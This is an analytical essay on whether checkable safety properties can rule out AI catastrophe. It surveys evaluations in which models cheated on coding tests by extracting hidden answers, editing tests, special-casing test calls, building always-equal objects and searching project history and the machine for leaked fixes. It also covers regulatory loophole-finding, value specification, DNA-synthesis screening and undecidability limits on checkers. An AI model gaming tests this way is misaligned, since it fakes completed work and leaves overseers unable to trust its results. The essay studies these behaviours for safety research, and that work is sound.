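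In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, this means giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculating the length of task that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

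| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Anyone who trusted the tests alone would have overestimated the model more than twentyfold relative to METR's usual rule, and METR had to detect the cheating and decide what counted as cheating to apply that rule. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

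METR measured how often a model cheats but did not vary its opportunities to cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied these in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by violating them. A task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, with a test that requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of one set of 349 tasks from real software projects, but 2.9% of simpler programming problems altered in the same way.

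Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. GPT-5 also created an object that evaluated as equal to any piece of text, which let two contradictory tests pass.

When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, the models could no longer benefit from editing them, but they could still cheat in other ways. Even so, this narrow rule worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, so a model that loses its main exploit does not always replace it with another. Hiding the tests completely brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

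Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared four ways of closing off exploits, separately and together. Thirteen models worked on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and training small models. They could complete these honestly, but could also take shortcuts such as reading leftover files that contained the answers. Across all models the results were:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
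|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Grader isolated from the model, with strict checks on its output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Each protection alone left more than half of the exploits in place. Together they removed 88%, while the share of tasks that models completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. This counts against a strong reading of premise 2, in which blocking one exploit moves the same amount of cheating elsewhere. But Thaman found exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs, which could miss new kinds of exploit. Thaman also expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve.

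Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat, and o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones, though neither increase is statistically significant on its own. Zhong and colleagues found instead that models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Their altered tasks had no honest solution, so difficulty could not make honest work less attractive. They suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it.

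Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the answers. The models worked on difficult problems from large software projects, with no network connection and no trace of the later fix in the project's history. Nearly all of them looked for the fix anyway. They typically made an honest attempt first and, when it stalled, searched the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the machine. Some of the commands Gui counts also have innocent uses, but the order of the search resembles a ranked list of places to look.

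Gui thinks the models learned this as a shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and does not regard it as a sign of intelligence. If Gui is right, a model may keep trying the next route out of habit, without calculating the consequences of each. It could still get around a narrow rule, but only by a route it happened to try.

### Repeated patching

In these experiments the researchers fixed the rules before the models started, but Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, kept adding rules during training. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model earns rewards under a set of regulations, 32 of them based on real regulations with the historical amendments removed. Whenever the model found a profitable loophole, the system wrote a rule against it, and any later plan that violated the rule earned nothing.

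In one setting the model had to reach a destination as cheaply as possible. It proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage because a checked bag would travel on, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. This one plan used loopholes that nine of the ten real amendments were meant to close. Across the 32 historical settings, the model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that real institutions later closed.

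Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds in five of the settings. The model's scores generally peaked early, so the rules did make cheating less rewarding, but the model kept finding new loopholes. Many of the later ones used the same mechanism as before while complying with the wording of the new rules. The researchers attribute this to rules that targeted the visible form of an exploit. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. Because a language model simulated the outcomes and another call to it judged whether loopholes matched, the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but cannot measure how well real regulations would hold up.

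Patching can also come to an end. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that searched coding environments for ways to cheat. It found many that the developers' existing clean-up had missed, and the developers repeated the search and clean-up until the agent could find no working exploit in any environment. Deleting a leaked answer from a coding environment removes the exploit however a model might describe it. Still, a more capable agent might find exploits that this one missed.

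Telling a model not to cheat has mixed results. The strictest of four prompts tested by Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible problems from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating, but did not prevent it, in four models during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Letting models stop and ask for human help worked well for some of them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

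### From cheating on tests to catastrophe

A model that cheats on tests defeats a check of usefulness rather than one of acceptability. The restrictions that researchers placed on the models, such as Gui's blocked network, are closer to a check of acceptability. Models probed that block, and it held. This shows that a mechanical restriction can survive a determined search, although keeping a model away from an answer achieves much less than excluding every catastrophe.

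Cheating also directly served the goal of passing the test, while causing a catastrophe might not serve a model's goal. A model would also have to be able to cause one. METR considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, and did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It found the detected misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also have caught more serious tendencies. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to hide them.

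The experiments therefore support premise 2 when a model is able to use an exploit that leads directly to reward. They support premise 1 only for the specific checks researchers tried, and modest engineering made several of those checks much tighter.

### Learning the intent behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed using patches as examples from which a system could infer a broader rule. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the list of rules grows. Armstrong would have the robot work out what these rules are meant to prevent and conclude that it should not break vases at all. He hoped that, given varied enough patches, a system might infer restrictions nobody had written down, such as not imprisoning small children. He left open whether this is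 possible, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

One argument in favour is that learning methods often favour simple explanations, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest explanation is not always the intended one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make them press the button" may fit the evidence more simply than any account of what they want. According to Arbital, examples made by people are also unlikely to cover all the ways a strategy can be bad.

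Liu and colleagues rewarded their model for getting round the wording of each rule and never for inferring its purpose, so the loopholes they found do not settle whether Armstrong's proposal would work. His proposal would need training that rewards the robot for inferring the purpose. Even if it worked, it would give up the mechanical check, because a program could confirm that the robot had inferred the right restriction only if it already had a statement of that restriction.

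Christiano replied, in a comment on Yudkowsky's article, that developers should avoid the whole design. He doubted that anyone would build advanced systems that maximise a goal while ad hoc penalties rule out the bad solutions, because the approach looks "totally doomed". He saw the problem as an argument against systems that pursue an explicitly defined goal, and expected sophisticated AI to work differently. Yudkowsky answered that even Christiano's preferred design, in which a system takes the actions its overseer would approve of, would probably involve maximising over a rich set of options once someone worked out the details.

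If a system does not search over consequences, blocking one action will not lead it to look for another with the same effect, so premise 2 is much weaker. Properties such as myopia aim to remove this search. But training is also a search, and it can favour exploits even if the finished model never compares plans. Liu and colleagues trained a model that found 61% of the historical loopholes, while a model they left unchanged found about 43% with the same growing list of rules and the same number of attempts. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one whose later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs, and the other did so in 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

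## How much about values and the world a sufficient property must contain

According to premise 3, a property that rules out every route to catastrophe must contain knowledge about values (which outcomes are catastrophic) and about the world (which actions lead to them). A designer can have either kind of knowledge without the other.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent earns rewards for reducing outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers knew that such a blackout would be terrible,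 but they had not foreseen how the agent would reduce small outages.

People can also know what an AI would do and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. A government might know in detail how an AI adviser would reorganise its courts, but its members might still disagree about whether the result would be a reform or the end of self-government.

### Complexity of value and Young's inequality

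Much of the support for Premise 4 comes from the thesis that human value is complex. On this view, no short formula captures what people care about, because they care about many things, such as health, friendship, fairness and novelty, that do not reduce to one another. Yudkowsky, the thesis's best-known defender, illustrates the danger of omitting just one value by describing a future that preserves everything people value except their dislike of boredom, and therefore repeats one excellent experience forever.

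Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes the related claim that any specification of harm, an external and ambiguous concept, is necessarily incomplete. For example, doctors who agree on all the facts about a patient may still disagree about whether chemotherapy that adds a few months of poor health does more harm than good.

Young's argument uses information theory. The *entropy* of a yes-or-no question measures how uncertain its answer is. If the answer is yes with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

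*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question with a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. Pick a case at random, let *X* be whether it is truly harmful, and let *Y* be the verdict that follows from the written specification. Then

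*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

where *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about harm that remains once someone knows the verdict. Young's claim is that some always remains:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) < *H*(*X*)

Mutual information can never exceed the entropy, and the two are equal exactly when the verdict settles every case. The inequality therefore expresses incompleteness in bits but does not explain it. Young's premise that harm is external to the specification does explain it, because harm then depends on circumstances and opinions the text does not contain. The premise is plausible for harm in general but would be false for something defined by the document itself, such as an illegal move in chess.

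Even if the premise is true, "no complete specification of harm" does not imply "no sufficient exclusion of harm". Suppose a robot hands out medicines on a hospital ward, and 4 of the 16 medicines in its cabinet would harm a particular patient. For a medicine picked at random, the question of whether it is harmful has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The hospital considers two rules:

| Rule | Medicines forbidden | Information about harm | Uncertainty left | Harmful medicines permitted |
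|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give the three medicines known to be dangerous to this patient | 3 harmful | 0.49 bits | 0.32 bits | 1 |
| Give only the eight medicines the patient has already taken safely | 4 harmful, 4 harmless | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits | 0 |

The list of dangerous medicines carries more information about harm, but a robot using it could kill the patient. The list of familiar medicines leaves half a bit of uncertainty, all of it about medicines that the robot will never hand out. Young's inequality holds for both rules, although only the list of familiar medicines is sufficient.

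A sufficient rule must leave no doubt about the cases it permits, so Young's argument would exclude such a rule only if there were some doubt about every useful action. One could believe this about everyday harm, since almost anything a system does leaves somebody slightly worse off, but it is much harder to believe about catastrophe. People may argue over whether a bakery's accounting program harms its bookkeeper, but nobody thinks that correctly adding up the week's sales is a catastrophe. Young still pursues guarantees, and develops verifiable safety bounds that physical mechanisms enforce whatever state the software is in.

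*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract. A contract cannot cover every eventuality, but it works because outside structure, such as courts and customs, fills the gaps. The paper proposes research on AI that can connect its instructions to this structure as people do. A mechanical check cannot refer doubtful cases to a court, so whoever writes it must decide them in advance, and the safe choice is to forbid them.

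*The Alignment Trap* (2025) treats completeness and sufficiency as the same thing. One of its theorems assumes that only one of a system's possible behaviours is safe. A system that gives a yes-or-no answer based on three yes-or-no inputs can receive 8 combinations of inputs, so it has 2⁸, or 256, possible behaviours, and on this assumption only one of them is safe. With *m* inputs, the safe fraction is 2 to the power of −2ᵐ, which shrinks very quickly as *m* grows. But if disaster follows only when the system answers yes to one particular combination, half of the 256 behaviours are safe. Rare behaviours can also be easy to specify. The paper's own example of a uniquely safe behaviour, always outputting zero, has about the shortest specification possible.

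*The Alignment Trap* also argues that no feasible network could store all the rules real-world safety requires, because they include a great many independent, arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos. That may be true of the rules for good conduct, but a property that only has to exclude catastrophes can leave out rules such as parking regulations and table manners.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

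Marklund and colleagues give the most precise version of the claim that safety requires a lot of information about values. In their model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes but can only give the agent a proxy for it. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

They define a catastrophe as an average result below a threshold that lies somewhere between the results of two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world into something that suits nobody.

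Let *V* be that threshold on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, and let *q* be a number slightly above the average result of maximising an arbitrary goal. Let *a* be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. If the agent is to stay above the threshold, the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy must be at least

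(1/*a*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))]

The expression in square brackets grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, the agent needs a list of safe outcomes to try in turn, and the factor 1/*a* is roughly the length of that list.

If *V* is 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, the bracket is about 2.3 bits and the whole bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. If *a* is instead one in a trillion, the bound is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a coding agent, whose outcomes are long histories of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the bound is prohibitive therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

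The result also depends on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning that one flood is bad teaches the agent nothing about a slightly deeper one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that share a reward, and replace the chance of attaining an outcome with the chance of attaining some member of a group. They argue that the list stays just as long if the members of a group are all attainable or all unattainable together. That condition is reasonable for groups of near-identical histories, but less so for a group as broad as "everybody is still alive next year". A capable agent could nearly always attain some member of that group, so *a* is close to 1 and a short list is enough.

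The bound applies to an agent that maximises its proxy without restraint. The same paper shows that an agent that does nothing, or acts at random, avoids catastrophe with no information about values. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, however few bits about values the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without that information. The theorem guarantees an improvement only on average, and the improvement may be small. It still counts against premise 4, because how much the designer must convey about values depends on how hard the system searches, and a property can restrict the search.

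### Which outcomes count as catastrophic

People who disagree about which of two thriving societies is better can still recognise extinction as a catastrophe, but recognising it is easier than specifying it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that AI systems should carry mathematical proofs that they meet human requirements. It counts "don't drive humanity extinct" among the complex requirements and recommends starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A simple formula like "at least eight billion people are alive" would permit a world in which all of them are unconscious. Adding "and awake" would still permit a world of prisoners. Each addition brings the specification closer to a full account of a good life, but its writer can stop once the remaining gaps no longer allow a catastrophe.

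Some researchers hoped to avoid relying on values by using an *impact measure*, which penalises a system for having large effects on the world, whether good or bad. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the host Daniel Filan asked how deliberately causing a hurricane to hit an important city differs from other changes in the weather, except that people care about it. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on impact measures, answered that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people value, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. Shah's example is a society that values human superiority at games above almost everything else. The Go program AlphaGo would be a catastrophe for that society, so a measure that doesn't account for values must either forbid AlphaGo for everyone or permit that society's catastrophe.

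The AlphaGo example shows that a useful property needs some information about values, but perhaps not much, since one sentence is enough to say that no actual society regards AlphaGo as a catastrophe. Hubinger suggests in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that a checker might also be able to look for values mostly in one place, the model's objective, if someone could separate it from a value-neutral optimisation procedure.

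Defining catastrophe is harder when people survive it. Suppose people hand 3% of the decisions they still control to AI systems each year, because the systems make those decisions better. After fifty years they control about 22% of what they started with. No single year's transfer looks like a disaster, so each one would pass a yearly check. A limit on the total would catch the trend, but someone would have to specify which decisions count, since control of the army matters more than control of traffic lights.

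Bad values could also become permanent. If an eighteenth-century government had had AI systems that enforced its laws perfectly and prevented any amendment, slavery might never have ended, even if everyone was well fed and the population grew. A specification written by that government would not have listed permanent slavery as a catastrophe. Anyone writing a specification now has the same difficulty, because people today don't see all of their own moral errors.

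People may endorse a disaster at the time. They might vote to merge all their institutions under one AI administrator because it has persuaded them, or because they misjudge the consequences. A property that depends on their approval would then fail to exclude the catastrophe. If the property doesn't depend on approval, it needs another standard, which would have to distinguish this merger from sweeping reforms that people voted for and that were improvements.

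A cautious property can cover many of these cases without resolving them. A rule that people must be able to undo within a month anything the system does would exclude most forms of permanent lock-in, whichever values are at stake, and would stop a gradual loss of control before it became irreversible. It would also forbid eradicating a disease, which is welcome even though it is irreversible. The rule's effectiveness also depends on how it defines "able to undo", because people who have the legal power to dismiss an AI administrator may no longer know how to run anything without it.

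Premise 4 is false as stated, because excluding catastrophe takes less information about values than ranking every pair of outcomes. Forbidding doubtful cases reduces the amount further, but also reduces usefulness. The hard cases still show that a list of obvious disasters, such as extinction, is too short.

### The DNA-synthesis dispute

Caution can also reduce how much a checker must know about the world, and a dispute about DNA synthesis shows by how much. Commercial suppliers and benchtop machines make DNA to order from a digital sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this as the step where a design becomes a physical molecule, which makes it a natural place for a safeguard.

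Tegmark and Omohundro discussed a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use advanced AI to make and release a deadly virus. They claimed that provably safe infrastructure could stop this kind of attack at every stage. For example, DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". In a similar example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an AI system would check that the risk of harmful uses of each sequence stays below a conservative bound, using a model of how molecular structures relate to disease.

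Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, replied that nobody could build such a model soon. He argued that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell much simpler than a human one. Simulating a body would also require measuring its starting state in more detail than anyone can. Dickson concluded that people should not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, and should expect even less from proofs about loss of control.

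*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that we can't deduce from physics alone.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that predicting the exact course of an infection would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation, but denies that a guarantee requires such a prediction. It argues that showing a virus cannot get into human cells is enough to show that it will not infect people. This requires checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling what happens in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no combination lets the virus in, the checker can pass it without predicting anyone's symptoms.

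### Sound over-approximation

This shortcut is a sound over-approximation. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of outcomes that could really happen if someone takes action *x*, and let *M*(*x*) be the set of outcomes the model includes. The model is sound if *M*(*x*) contains all of *R*(*x*), whatever else it contains. If nothing in *M*(*x*) is catastrophic, then nothing in *R*(*x*) is either. The reverse does not hold, so a checker may reject a safe action because *M*(*x*) includes a catastrophe that could not really happen.

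A sound model can be very crude. Suppose a chemical vessel is at 50 degrees, its seal fails at 90, and its temperature can rise by at most 2 degrees a minute. Any operation that takes less than 20 minutes is safe for the seal. This upper limit is all we need to know about how the temperature changes. We don't have to predict whether it will rise or fall, or know how the chemicals mix. But the limit must hold in every situation the guarantee covers, including a fault in the cooling system.

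A model that usually predicts well can lack this feature. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody certified how far the approximation could be from reality, so it could not support a guarantee without another safeguard, such as a monitor that detects errors and switches control to a backup.

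The cell-entry test checks whether a virus could get into a human cell, rather than whether it would make people ill. Every virus that infects people must be able to enter their cells, so a test that never missed a virus with this ability would catch them all. It would also flag many harmless viruses.

### What the cell-entry test would miss and forbid

The test covers only the danger it describes. Many toxins cause harm without a virus entering a cell, and the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly includes toxic chemicals. Many harmful bacteria live outside cells. A disease of wheat or rice could cause a famine without infecting a person. Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into human cells by gene editing, which would not need to enter by themselves. A virus that cannot enter human cells may also have descendants that can, so the checker must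 either model mutation or limit its guarantee to the sequence as ordered.

Developers could add a test for each of these dangers. Each test would need its own biology, and whoever lists the dangers would have to know what can go wrong and what matters to them. Choosing "enters human cells" already reflects a judgment that human infection is the thing to prevent. Deciding what matters also depends partly on knowing what can go wrong, because an author who doesn't know that a crop disease can cause a famine won't think to value the crop.

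The test would also forbid useful products. Gene therapies often use modified viruses to carry working genes into a patient's cells, which is what the test detects. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that the test would rule out some of these therapies. Vaccines made from weakened live viruses would fail for the same reason. A broader version that flagged anything able to bind to the surface of human cells would also exclude many ordinary drugs.

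The calculation itself might also be wrong. Predictions about how proteins interact contain errors, and a sound test must err only on the side of caution. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins, human cells have 3,000 relevant surface proteins, and the test rejects any virus with at least one suspicious pair among the resulting 30,000. If the test is so cautious that it flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, a harmless virus will produce three false alarms on average, and only about 5% of harmless viruses will pass. A less cautious test would pass more of them but might also pass a dangerous one.

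*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a way to permit some of what the test forbids. Laboratories would develop antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein, store the recipes in a database, and refuse to synthesise only the sequences for which no antibody works. The environment would be monitored for those sequences. The paper acknowledges that this is too hard for current capabilities. The scheme would also weaken the guarantee, because an antibody that works in the laboratory might not reach patients in time.

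Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on the same post. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe for humans. They had assumed a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and the machine would only need to come with a proof that it makes nothing else. This is much easier to verify than what Dickson attacked. It is also weaker than readers would expect from "a proof of safety", because it shows only that the machine keeps to the list, and the board must still judge which sequences are safe.

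| Check on a sequence | Knowledge of biology needed for each check | Dangers it could pass | Useful products it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to known hazards | A list of known hazards | Hazards unlike those on the list | Few |
| Cell-entry test | How viral and human surface proteins interact | Toxins, crop diseases and others outside its scope | Some gene therapies and vaccines |
| List of permitted sequences | None, once the board has decided | Mistakes by the board | Anything the board has not yet approved |
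| Simulation of whole bodies | Nearly all of human biology | In principle, only harm outside the body | Few |

Existing screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that AI-assisted design can produce sequences with a known dangerous function that such screening may fail to recognise. Similarity screening is not a sound over-approximation, because it flags only sequences that resemble a listed hazard and so misses real hazards that don't. The other checks in the table close that gap, with different trade-offs. Neither the cell-entry test nor the list of permitted sequences requires precise prediction, which Dickson rightly says is out of reach.

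### Approximating people

Most routes to catastrophe that worry alignment researchers involve human behaviour, which has no boundary equivalent to a cell membrane. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expresses doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. It suggests treating their behaviour as *nondeterministic*. The model would list what each person might do without assigning probabilities, and the safety specification would have to hold for every possibility. For example, the designers of a lift don't need to predict which buttons passengers will press if the lift is safe whichever ones they choose.

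The same method gives poor results when people could do real damage. Suppose an AI system answers questions from the operators of a dam, and the model covers everything an operator could do after reading an answer, including opening all the gates. Under this model, no answer is safe, and neither is silence, because an operator could open the gates without reading anything. To give a useful result, the model has to exclude some of the operators' possible actions, which requires a claim about psychology.

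One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and another sketched a candidate. It assumes that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than *N* bits of information, limits each use of the AI system to communicating at most one bit, and ends use of the system after *N* uses. The second commenter also listed problems with this proposal, starting with the fact that nobody knows a good value for *N*. A thousand bits of manipulation in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand in a year. The system could also leak information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. Drugs or disease can affect people's minds without any message, so the physical environment would need a separate check.

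*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the approach to domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but considers safe chatbots a poor fit. Even in physics, sound abstractions of physical laws are challenging to construct, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions.

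*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more general reply to doubts about world models. It argues that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which they could not do if the world were too complex to predict. So if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This answers the claim that such models cannot exist, but it does not show that people will have one they can check before the dangerous system has its own. A checker must also predict more than a planner does, because it has to handle every plan it might be shown rather than only the one the planner intends to carry out.

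## What undecidability results do and do not rule out

Any checker that has to judge every possible plan also faces a mathematical limit that better knowledge of biology or psychology would not remove. A question about programs is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Several recent papers use undecidability to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. If no useful property could be verified, premise 1 would follow, because any property a program could check would leave some catastrophic strategies open.

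### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that adds up a column of figures stops at the end of the column, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never stops. Running a program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

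In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. Suppose a program *H* could. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code, loops forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so *H* cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell which is which. The theorem covers whether a program ever prints the letter X and, if catastrophe is precisely defined, whether it ever does something catastrophic. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

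Both theorems assume a general-purpose programming language with unlimited time and memory, and they rule out only a single method that works for every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program, such as one that adds up a list of numbers, always finishes.

### A puzzle followed by a forbidden act

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs an AI assistant has written. The gatekeeper can read the code and has an exact definition of what is forbidden. One rule forbids programs from ever performing a particular operation, such as opening a safe.

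For any program *Q*, one can build a new program that runs *Q* and opens the safe if *Q* stops. The new program is safe exactly when *Q* runs forever. A gatekeeper that could recognise every safe program would therefore recognise every *Q* that never stops, which would solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues on containing superintelligence.

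*Q* can be ordinary mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any practical test, but certifying that it never opens the safe would require proving the conjecture.

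### What finite evidence can confirm

In Pérez-Acle's model, a *rulebook* describes a set of programs, each of which has a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. For an unsafe program, the certificate can be the number of steps after which it opens the safe, since the gatekeeper can run it for that long and see. For each of three rules, the paper works out whether one rulebook could cover every program that breaks the rule, and whether another could cover every program that obeys it:

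| Rule | Can a rulebook cover all violations? | Can a rulebook cover all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The rule about secrets does not count differences in timing as leaks. If the two outputs differ at the same position, the program has leaked. But if one run has published a number and the other has not, the second run may just be slow. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately when it receives the first secret, but when it receives the second, it runs *Q* first and publishes 0 only if *Q* stops. This program leaks exactly when *Q* runs forever, so no rulebook can cover every leak.

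The rule about requests fails for similar reasons. A request that has waited for a year may still get an answer, and a program that has answered a million requests may leave the next one unanswered.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a type of behaviour only when a finite record of what a program has done is enough to establish it, whatever the program does afterwards. Such a record can show that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never opens the safe", because the program could still open it later. For a universal guarantee that a machine can check, Pérez-Acle advises writing rules that a finite record can confirm.

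If programs can receive infinitely many different inputs, no property of behaviour alone can be both confirmable from a finite record and sufficient to exclude catastrophe, unless no program has it. Suppose the catastrophe is opening a safe, and a finite record of a program's behaviour is enough to establish the property. The record covers a finite number of inputs, so another program could match it exactly and open the safe on some other input. That program would have the property too. A property that is both confirmable and sufficient must therefore also depend on how the program is written, as "contains no instruction that opens the safe" does.

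A sound rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, but it always omits some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook omits. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain that certificate, because it would then have certified a program that opens the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but has no certificate. If the rulebook's checking procedure is *n* bits long, the omitted program is about *n* bits long plus a fixed amount of code for the search. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long.

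Adding the omitted program by hand produces a new rulebook that omits another program, and the number of omitted programs is always infinite. But the program used in the proof never does anything visible, so nobody loses anything by refusing it. The proof shows that a sound rulebook is incomplete, but not that it omits anything useful.

### Time limits and random programs

If a program may run for only *T* steps, a gatekeeper can always check whether it breaks the rule in that time by running it for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the forbidden operation does no harm. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, then breaks the rule if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever it leaves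 the program enough steps to act on it. When eight checkers were each tested on a program built this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the one that ran the program for the full *T* steps was ever right.

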